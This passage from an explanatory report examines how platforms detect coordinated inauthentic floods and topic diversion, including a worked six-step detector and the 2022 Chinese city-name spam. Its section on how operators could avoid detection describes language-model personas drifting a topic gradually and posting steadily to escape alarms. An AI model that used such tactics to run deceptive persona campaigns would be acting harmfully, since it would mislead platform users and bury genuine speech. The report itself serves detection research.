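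The formula assumes that there is a single group, that its members all coordinate to the same degree, and that the scores of different pairs are independent. Real campaigns don't fit these assumptions as neatly. When the team applied its methods to the same 26 campaigns, it nearly always found a group denser than chance would produce, whether or not that group was the campaign. Under one definition of chance, the signal in ten networks was too weak for any method to be reliable. All ten contained a significantly dense group, but the main method did no better than random selection at identifying campaign members in any of them.

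Combining every kind of activity did not solve the problem either. The median share of flagged accounts that belonged to the campaign was only 4 to 22 percent, depending on how chance was defined. The team's best result, using reposts, was a median F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best of the 20 methods in the earlier comparison. To reach 0.62, the team had to tell the program how many campaign accounts to look for.

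A dense group is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a campaign. This is especially true of patriotic posts. On China's National Day, a great many people may post "I love China" within the same hour, and a detector that treats every shared burst as suspicious would flag them all. But when Iannucci and colleagues allowed for people reacting to the same popular item at the same time, half of their networks showed no sign of coordination, partly because the data included few genuine users of each item. Still, a researcher who treats more shared behaviour as normal may miss more real coordination.

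### What language models change

For fact-checkers, the main effect of language models is more versions of the same claim. A program that looks for exact copies of a sentence will miss a rewording, but one that compares meanings may still match it to an earlier fact-check, because the false claim has to stay recognisable if readers are to believe it.

Language models weaken account-based detectors more, because fluent writing used to be some evidence of a human author. Olejnik cites a test of election disinformation from 13 language models in which people could tell machine-written from human text only 42 percent of the time. Better software might outperform people, but genuine users also write and translate with language models, so proof that a machine wrote a post would not show that the person behind it was invented. Unusually steady opinions and style may still be a clue that a persona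 is fake, but this is untested.

Among coordination detectors, those that look for copied text are the most vulnerable to language models, which can word each post differently. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to vary their posting rhythms too, which would weaken detectors that rely on exact timing. A network can't vary its target as easily. To bury the notice for Saturday under #KeepStAnnes, its accounts have to post under that hashtag before Saturday.

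A network's technical infrastructure may also reveal it. Pote and colleagues studied the apps that accounts in 43 past operations had used to post on Twitter. They found 48 apps named "erased" followed by a string of digits in a dozen apparently unrelated campaigns. They attribute this to several operators renting the same posting service.

Some of the accounts they found posted harmless material. One group of apps in the Saudi and Egyptian campaigns published only religious messages. According to a Stanford report that Pote and colleagues cite, automated religious tweets in the Saudi campaign served as cover for political promotion. In Ecuador, 260 accounts mixed politics with football and shopping offers. A moderator reading the football posts one by one would have had little reason to object to them, but the accounts all used the same management tool, and about a sixth of the account pairs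 rose and fell in activity almost together.

Adding app use to five other signals improved detection only moderately, raising the median AUC across 26 campaigns from 0.56 to 0.64. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random fake account above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Outsiders can no longer repeat the analysis on new posts because X has stopped publishing which app sent each one, though X presumably still has that information.

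All of these campaigns ended by 2021, so they show which traces operators left before capable language models were available to them. An operator who can afford separate software and connections for every persona could remove some of those traces.

### Where the labels come from

Most detectors learn from labelled examples, and all of them need labels for testing. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the test will not reveal the error, because the detector and the test will share it.

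Suppose a team trains a detector on posts by people whom other users have accused of belonging to the 50 cent party. About 65 percent of such posts argue or taunt, so the detector will learn to treat argument as a sign of a government commenter. If it flagged every argument and taunt, it would catch about 65 percent of the accused posts, which might look like a respectable result. But it would catch only about 6 percent of the posts from the Weibo accounts in the leaked emails, and almost none of the posts in the emails themselves. It would also flag sincere nationalists, who argue a great deal. The team could not tell from its own test data that the detector was only reproducing the public's suspicions.

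Lists of accounts that platforms have removed are better, because platforms can see logins and other private information. But the lists contain only the accounts that platforms caught. Tian and Rizoiu found that rapid, emotional reposting was typical of the campaigns in Twitter's archive, and that a detector trained on the archive learned to rely on it. When they set the detector to flag 10 percent of genuine users, it missed 58 percent of the accounts that Twitter had linked to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Those accounts mostly wrote original posts through Twitter's own website, and only 14 percent of their tweets were reposts. Twitter found them some other way, but nobody knows how many similar accounts it missed.

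The choice of genuine accounts can also distort a test. Iannucci and colleagues became suspicious when their crudest definitions of chance gave the best scores. The campaign accounts in their data had long histories, while the genuine ones had at most 100 posts each from selected dates. A detector could separate the two partly by how much of each account's history the researchers had collected. The team suggests that the result may also arise because the platforms' lists miss accounts that hide better.

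Leaked records avoid much of this, because operators listed the accounts themselves, whether or not the posts looked suspicious. The Zhanggong posts and the leaked comments on which Miller tested his models are therefore unusually valuable. But leaks are rare, and a detector trained on posts by one district's civil servants may work poorly on posts by anyone else.

### What only claim-checking can catch

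A coordination detector needs at least two accounts, and usually a fair amount of activity from each. Pote and colleagues excluded accounts with fewer than 10 tweets, and Ariyarathne and colleagues required at least 20 in their test of bots. If a single new account posts that the nurse behind #KeepStAnnes lost her last job for stealing, the detector has no other account to compare it with. The accusation could still ruin her reputation by Saturday, particularly if real residents repeat it. A fact-checker could test the claim by calling her former employer.

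Many campaigns spread falsehoods. Pote and colleagues found two groups of accounts belonging to Russia's Internet Research Agency that were linked by a false story both had promoted, about an invented incident at a business called Columbian Chemicals. The groups had no accounts in common and posted through different versions of a custom tool, perhaps so that the discovery of one would not expose the other. Another Russian group used 12 accounts to repost real newspapers alongside fake local news outlets with names such as "TodayPittsburgh". Checking the fake outlets' stories could have led investigators to those accounts.

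Checking claims also works when the people spreading a falsehood are genuine. In the 2020 US election, the largest deceptive network got most of its audience from reshares by ordinary users, who were neither fake nor coordinated. Removing the network's accounts would have left its claims in circulation wherever people had copied them.

Schroeder and colleagues prefer to look for coordination partly because platforms then don't have to decide what is true. But they note that professional fact-checkers have proved "remarkably accurate and consistent", so the difficulty of judging truth is a weaker objection to fact-checking than it may seem. A stronger objection is that an operator can invent accusations faster than anyone can investigate them. It makes sense for a platform with limited staff to start with claims that name a person or could put someone in danger, however many accounts have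 posted them.

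## Looking for topic diversion and volume instead of contested claims

A detector aimed at distraction would look for a conversation that suddenly fills with posts about something else, then check whether the accounts behind those posts are independent. Researchers have tested most parts of such a detector, though nobody seems to have tested them all together. The combined detector could probably identify a flood in a single conversation, such as #KeepStAnnes on the Friday before the gathering. It would work badly across a whole platform, and it could not establish who organised the flood.

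### How the detector would work

A platform, or a researcher with access to its data, would go through six steps:

1. Choose a conversation, defined by a hashtag, a thread or the name of a place. Here it is #KeepStAnnes.
2. Estimate how many posts it normally gets at that hour. Suppose the usual number on a Friday evening is 20 an hour, and this Friday it is 400.
3. Score each new post for its relevance to what people were discussing before the rise. Of the 400 posts, 320 have nothing to do with the hospital.
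4. Check whether the accounts behind the irrelevant posts are new or linked. Most of them are a few weeks old and also use #CanalBlossom.
5. Measure how much harder genuine posts have become to find. The first 20 search results used to be about the hospital, and now only six are.
6. Send the evidence to a person, who decides whether the accounts are deceiving other users and what to do about it.

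The first two steps need only counts, so a platform could run them on many conversations and use the slower steps only where the number of posts suddenly rises. As with coordination detection, no step depends on whether a post is true.

Stukal and colleagues found that Russian bots reacted more strongly to the opposition's online activity than to its street protests. The list of conversations to watch should therefore include online campaigns that have not announced a gathering, as well as planned protests.

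### Measuring the burst

*Cross Event Detection and Topic Evolution Mining in cross events* (2026) uses a formula for the second step. If *N* posts arrive in an hour and each has a probability *P* of containing a certain phrase, the expected number with the phrase is *NP* and the standard deviation is √(*NP*(1 − *P*)). Suppose people in the region write 20,000 posts an hour and one in 1,000 normally uses #KeepStAnnes. The expected number is then 20 and the standard deviation about 4.5, so 400 posts with the hashtag in an hour would be 85 standard deviations above normal.

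*P* has to come from an earlier period. The paper defines it over the whole dataset, but its printed equation takes it from the same hour as the count, which would make the expected number always equal the observed one. The score is also very sensitive. An hour with 29 posts when 20 were expected would score above 0.9999 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet chance alone would produce an hour that busy about 25 times a month.

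A higher threshold would remove many of these false alarms, but not the ones caused by news. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data from Social Media* (2026) measured how far the volume of posts about vaccines rose above its usual level. The volume of Danish tweets about Moderna's vaccine was almost 38 standard deviations above normal on 16 November 2020, the day the company announced its trial results. German tweets about AstraZeneca's vaccine reached 23 standard deviations above normal on the day Germany suspended it.

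Different measures of volume can flag very different numbers of accounts. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) looked for puppet accounts on a platform where AI agents talk to one another. Of 174,458 agents, 98,504 had posted several times within seconds, but only 410 had posted an unusually large total and only 27 had joined a synchronised rush into one thread. The study also looked for near-identical text, and counted an agent as a puppet if it met any of these tests. A manual check of 200 flagged accounts found that 94 percent were puppets. The researchers could not say how many puppets they had missed, and expected the text test to overlook paraphrases.

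### Judging relevance

A language model can do the third step. *Topic-Conversation Relevance (TCR) Dataset and Benchmarks* (2024) used GPT-4 to rate how relevant parts of meeting transcripts were to each agenda item, from 0 (not relevant) to 3 (very relevant), and checked how reliably it noticed when people were not discussing an item. A hashtag has no agenda, so the detector would have to work out the subject from earlier posts.

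Other methods compare whole conversations over time. *The Drift of #MyBodyMyChoice Discourse on Twitter* (2022) describes one by VanDam and Tan that calculates a hashtag's daily mix of topics and tests statistically for a change. *Using Network Analysis on Twitter Data to Identify Threats* (2021) grouped the hashtags that appeared alongside those of Indonesian activists. Several groups pointed to accounts trying to steer the discussion towards other subjects. One included calls to impeach the president, while others consisted of references to K-pop fans or of random strings such as "fa17" and "5cn2".

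Ordinary conversations wander too, so a change of subject is weak evidence by itself. *CODY* (2023) counted a conversation as hijacked if another hashtag had become more central than the original by the end. This happened in about 67 percent of the conversations it examined, usually near the beginning. In one German example, people moved from climate protection to speed limits. The study suggests that many of them were taking a position against the original post, which is normal in an argument.

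### Checking the accounts and the lost views

New accounts are easy to count, and *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a method that compares the number created each day with the usual daily number. The method might have worked on the Chinese commenters. King and colleagues found that those in Zhanggong created an average of 7.7 accounts a month, but 156 in February 2014, when President Xi called for better guidance of online opinion at a meeting he chaired.

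The text can also link accounts, but strict rules miss a lot. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) defines a flood as a tweet of more than six words that more than two accounts, all unverified, have duplicated more than ten times. This rule excludes "I love China" because it is too short, and it would also miss reworded posts. The detector would work better if it combined account ages with coordination methods that compare shared hashtags, links and posting times.

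The fifth step matters because a large number of posts may not disturb anyone. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2025) collected nearly every post published on TikTok in one hour. The five most active accounts each posted between 1,500 and 6,000 times in that hour, and their posts averaged 1.9 views.

Outsiders can seldom measure how many views other people's posts have lost. *Attentional DoS* (Toya, Sugano and colleagues, 2026) studied users on X who repost something, undo the repost and repost it again, which returns it to their followers' timelines. The paper compares this to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a computer with requests. It found no evidence that the practice took readers away from other posts, but the team had no data on which posts X had shown to which users.

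### Why the share of fake posts matters

Imagine that the finished detector catches 90 percent of fake posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones. Its precision would then vary widely:

| Share of posts that are fake | Share of flagged posts that are fake | Genuine posts flagged for each fake one caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 380 | 4.5% | 21 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 5.5 |
| 1 in 20 | 49% | 1.1 |
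| 1 in 10 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 0.06 |

The top row is based on King and colleagues' totals for all Chinese commercial sites, which carried about 80 billion posts a year, or 220 million a day. At that volume, the detector would wrongly flag about 11 million posts a day. But in a burst where half the posts are fake, 95 percent of its flags would be correct.

That figure assumes someone has already found such a burst, and most bursts have innocent causes. If 1,000 conversations burst in a day, ten of them because of floods, a detector with the same error rates for whole conversations would flag nine floods and about 50 innocent bursts. Only about 15 percent of its flags would be right. But a few reviewers could check 59 conversations in a day, while nobody could check 11 million posts.

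High scores can also mislead when they are measured on platforms full of fakes. On the platform for AI agents, the detectors flagged two-thirds of the accounts as puppets, which made 94 percent precision fairly easy to achieve. If 6 percent of the flags were wrong, the detectors flagged about 6,900 of at most 66,000 genuine accounts, a false-alarm rate of at least 10 percent.

Diversion and volume are therefore useful for examining a conversation that may be under attack, but not for screening everything on a platform.

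### The city-name spam of November 2022

A flood of spam on Twitter shows how hard such an examination can be. On 24 November 2022, a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people blamed COVID restrictions for obstructing the victims' escape. Protests spread to Beijing, Shanghai and other cities. Twitter searches for those cities' names in Chinese returned page after page of advertisements for escorts and gambling. Suspected spam accounts at one point supplied more than 95 percent of the latest results for "Beijing", according to an analysis quoted in Popular Science's *Twitter overwhelmed by NSFW spam during protests in China*.

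Twitter spam during protests in China looked like a government's attempt to hide them. NPR's *Twitter bots surfaced during Chinese protests. Who's behind them remains a mystery* (2022) identified more than 3,500 accounts that had mentioned China's three largest cities and tweeted over 72 times a day. Their number peaked on 28 November, at the height of the protests, and fell in early December. Alex Stamos, director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, wrote that the spam initially looked like an intentional attack.

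Five days later Stamos was less certain. He thought Twitter's ability to fight spam in other languages might simply be collapsing, according to *Twitter's Chinese "sex bots" may just be sex bots* (Matsakis, 2022). Matsakis also contacted one of the advertisers, who asked where in Beijing the client was. Similar advertisements filled the results of Chinese-language searches for Berlin and London.

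The best evidence against a state flood is in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, by Stamos's colleague David Thiel. Platforms can take days to remove spam, so anyone who searches past posts will find the most spam in the last few days, even if the amount has not changed. Thiel tested this by searching for the names of 39 cities several times:

- A search begun on 29 November showed a surge on the 27th and 28th.
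- A longer search, begun a day later, showed plenty of similar spam before the fire, with a lull just before the protests.
- A search on 4 December showed even more spam than at the November peak, although the protests had largely ended.
- When Thiel repeated the original search on 8 December, the peak of about 70,000 tweets on 28 November had shrunk by almost half.

NPR's peak on the same day may partly reflect the same delay. Thiel found more spam in December, which seems to conflict with NPR's finding of fewer bots, but NPR counted very active accounts in three cities and its data ended on 1 December.

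Thiel also argued that a government would have flooded the protesters' own hashtags instead of the names of whole cities. This argument is less persuasive, because someone who has only heard a rumour of a protest doesn't know its hashtag and will search for the city. A censor might especially want to stop that person from finding out more.

DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, agreed in *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) that the spammers had been trying to sell things and had buried the protests by accident. It pointed out that gambling bots use the names of places with popular sports teams. In May 2024, similar bots filled Chinese searches for "Australia" on the day Australian television broke a story about a Chinese spy.

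The dispute resumed in January 2026, when Nikita Bier, head of product at X (formerly Twitter), accused the Chinese government of flooding searches with pornography "whenever there is political unrest". Domino Theory's *X Says China Floods Site With Porn to Drown Out Unrest* quotes Bier as saying China had a pool of 5 to 10 million accounts. The accusation deserves attention because X can see logins and other records that outsiders can't. But Bier made it in reply to users complaining about X's search, and The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* notes that X released no data and did not explain the number.

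In *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026), Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues looked for this kind of flood and found almost no sign of it. They identified 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X that mostly posted the same texts as one another. Only 0.038 percent of the accounts' posts were political. The accounts' activity surged in November 2024, two days after a driver killed 35 people in the city of Zhuhai. To test whether the accounts were burying news of the attack, the researchers counted posts containing words that someone searching for it might use. Just 3 of the accounts' 207,534 written posts in that period (0.001 percent) contained words about the attack itself, compared with 0.316 percent of posts by ordinary Chinese-language users. Including the city's name raised the figures only to 0.074 and 0.475 percent.

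Money was a more likely cause. X had just changed how it paid users for engagement, and the coordinated accounts used words about the payments seven times as often as ordinary users did. The study covers only one attack and only posts that X had labelled as Japanese, and its method cannot detect accounts that vary their wording. Its findings make Bier's "whenever" hard to believe, but they do not settle what happened in 2022.

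On the published evidence, the spam of 2022 was probably commercial, perhaps with a few government accounts mixed in. The six steps would have needed some changes to find it. Escort advertisements already filled the results for "Beijing" before the fire, so a detector that learned the subject from all earlier posts would have rated them as relevant. It would need to learn the subject from established accounts with real followers. The new and long-dormant accounts would rightly have looked suspicious, but Thiel points out that commercial spammers use such accounts too.

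A reviewer could therefore have concluded that deceptive accounts were hiding news of the protests without knowing whether they worked for a government ministry or an escort agency. Twitter could have removed them in either case. Preparing for imitators would also have been wise. Thiel, quoted by Harrison Dupré in *Futurism*, said the spam had drowned people out so well that a government might copy it.

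### Innocent floods

Real people also fill conversations with irrelevant posts. DFRLab researchers told NPR that when the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, fans of Korean and Chinese pop stars added hashtags about the visit to posts promoting their idols. *Structure and Context of Retweet Coordination in the 2022 U.S. Midterm Elections* (2025) looked for accounts that retweeted in suspiciously similar ways, and found the most in a group promoting K-pop bands for music awards. Fans can be off topic, numerous and well organised, so they could pass the first four steps even if nobody had invented a persona.

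A conversation can split between two legitimate subjects because both are in the news. Zhuhai was hosting an air show the week of the attack there, so a search for the city's name would have returned posts about both events. Enthusiasts posting pictures of aircraft would have pushed down news of the killings without intending to.

Activists often change a hashtag's subject on purpose. #FamilyTravelHacks was for tips on travelling with children until President Trump's 2017 travel ban, when activists repurposed it. Opponents of COVID vaccination adopted #MyBodyMyChoice, a slogan of the abortion rights movement. *How to Hijack Twitter* (2020) found that supporters of the AfD, a far-right German party, were much more likely than other users to post under rival parties' hashtags. This presumably annoys the rival parties, but the people doing it are real and do not hide their views. A platform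 that removed them for being off topic would be taking sides in a political argument.

### How operators could avoid detection

A language model could change the subject gradually. One persona asks whether the new hospital will have enough parking, another complains about parking in the town centre, and by evening everyone is discussing the council's parking charges. Each post is a plausible reply to the last. If the share of posts about the closure fell by 2 percent an hour, an alarm set for a sudden 10 percent drop would not go off, even though the share would be down 38 percent after a day.

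The detector could compare each hour with a fixed starting point instead of the previous hour. Because most conversations drift anyway, it could also calculate how much of the change came from new or linked accounts. This would fail if residents took up the parking question themselves. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) found that coordinated campaigns that draw in many ordinary users look much like uncoordinated activity. A patient operator with a few good personas would probably escape detection, as the Russian troll who brought up olives might have.

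Operators could also avoid bursts by posting steadily. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found fairly constant activity in some state campaigns and bursts in others. A steady flood would raise the estimate of normal volume until nothing looked unusual, as the escort advertisements did. The fifth step could still reveal the flood, because it would make genuine posts hard to find every day.

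Steady posting is also harder. Keeping up a flood for a month instead of a day takes about 30 times as many posts, and the accounts have to avoid removal for longer while giving coordination detectors more behaviour to compare. An operator who learns on Thursday about a gathering on Saturday doesn't have time for it.

### The danger of policing relevance

A rule against irrelevant posts could silence more people than the flood does. People posting under #KeepStAnnes may tell jokes, ask after a neighbour's mother or offer lifts to the town hall, all of which help keep a campaign together. A government could also use the rule against its critics by declaring complaints about a hospital off topic under a hashtag for a national holiday.

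Software is not very good at identifying which digressions people value. *Single-Pass, Adaptive Natural Language Filtering* (2017) tested a relevance filter on a technology news forum. A basic version rejected 33 of the 59 comments in one discussion. The rejected comments had an average karma (the forum's measure of reputation) of 3,983, compared with 3,312 for those it kept. A more flexible version rejected about a third of the comments but did not raise the average karma.

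Off-topic posting should therefore only be a reason to investigate the accounts. A platform should act when it finds that one operator is posing as many people, or that accounts are breaking automation or spam rules that apply regardless of topic. This protects the fans, the aircraft enthusiasts and the AfD's supporters, provided they are who they appear to be. It also means leaving some real diversions alone, including cheerful slogans that government employees post under their own names.

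### What to do about a flood

Fact-checking doesn't help here, because a label confirming that the cherry trees are in bloom would leave the nurse's notice as hard to find as before. The remedy has to make genuine posts visible again.

The most direct way is to change the ranking. Northcutt, Leon and Chen (2020), in *Comment Ranking Diversification in Forum Discussions*, filled each place in a list by weighing a comment's score against its similarity to the comments already chosen, with 75 percent of the weight on the score. Over 100 trials, three people judged the top five comments to be more varied and less repetitive than those ranked by score alone. Under #KeepStAnnes, this method would push down most of the posts about cherry trees, even if a language model had worded each one differently. But it might also push down posts by the hospital's supporters, who have good reason to repeat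 the time and place, so the platform would need to apply it only to the suspicious accounts.

Ranking can also cause the problem. In 2023, X began placing replies from paying users above other replies. According to DFRLab, spammers paid for this priority, and their advertisements crowded out genuine replies under popular posts. Three Chinese-language political bloggers said that people had become less active in discussions as a result. Their accounts are anecdotal, but evidence that irrelevant posts reduce participation is rare.

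Posting limits are easy to introduce but do little alone. With a limit of ten posts a day, someone would need 350 accounts to publish 3,500 posts in a day. DFRLab found accounts on sale for less than 50 cents each, so 350 would cost under $175. Limits also need to count deleted posts and cancelled reposts, because some accounts delete their posts to get around Twitter's daily maximum, according to research cited by Toya and colleagues. Limiting how often new accounts can post under one hashtag would hamper a flood more, but it would also restrict a resident who had joined that morning to support the hospital.

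Speed matters more than precision at first, because if reviewers take four days to remove the flood, they will finish after Saturday. The platform could rank suspicious posts lower within minutes, since that is easy to reverse, and suspend accounts only after a person has checked them. It could then show the posts that the flood had buried to people who searched for the hashtag at the time, and restore the hashtag to any trending list it had dropped off because of the spam. Nobody appears to have measured how well such repairs work.

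### What platforms would have to share

Outsiders can't run most of these steps at present. They would need:

- Posts as users originally saw them, including spam that the platform later removed, with the time of removal. Without these, every recent week will seem to contain a surge.
- How often the platform showed each post, and how high it appeared in search results.
- The age of each account, and whether it shares phone numbers, software or connections with others. The platform could replace the details with group numbers to protect people's privacy.
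- The dates of changes to ranking, payments and registration. In Ichikawa and colleagues' study, a researcher who knew about the Zhuhai attack but not about X's new payments could easily have blamed the wrong one.
- The cases that reviewers dismissed as well as those they acted on, so that researchers can calculate false-alarm rates.

A dissident who deletes a post may be in danger if a copy survives, so platforms should separate spam they removed from posts that people deleted themselves. They could share only the number of posts people deleted, and let only approved researchers see the removed spam.

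Platforms have shared more in the past. In 2020, Twitter disclosed a Chinese state-linked network of 23,750 core accounts and about 150,000 others that amplified them. Domino Theory reports that these disclosures stopped after Elon Musk bought the company. X now displays the country where each account is based, though a VPN can disguise it. The Strategist argues that the EU's Digital Services Act may require more, because it obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from manipulation by fake or automated accounts. If X released the records behind Bier's accusation, researchers could check whether those millions of accounts became active before or after each protest, and how many genuine posts disappeared from view.
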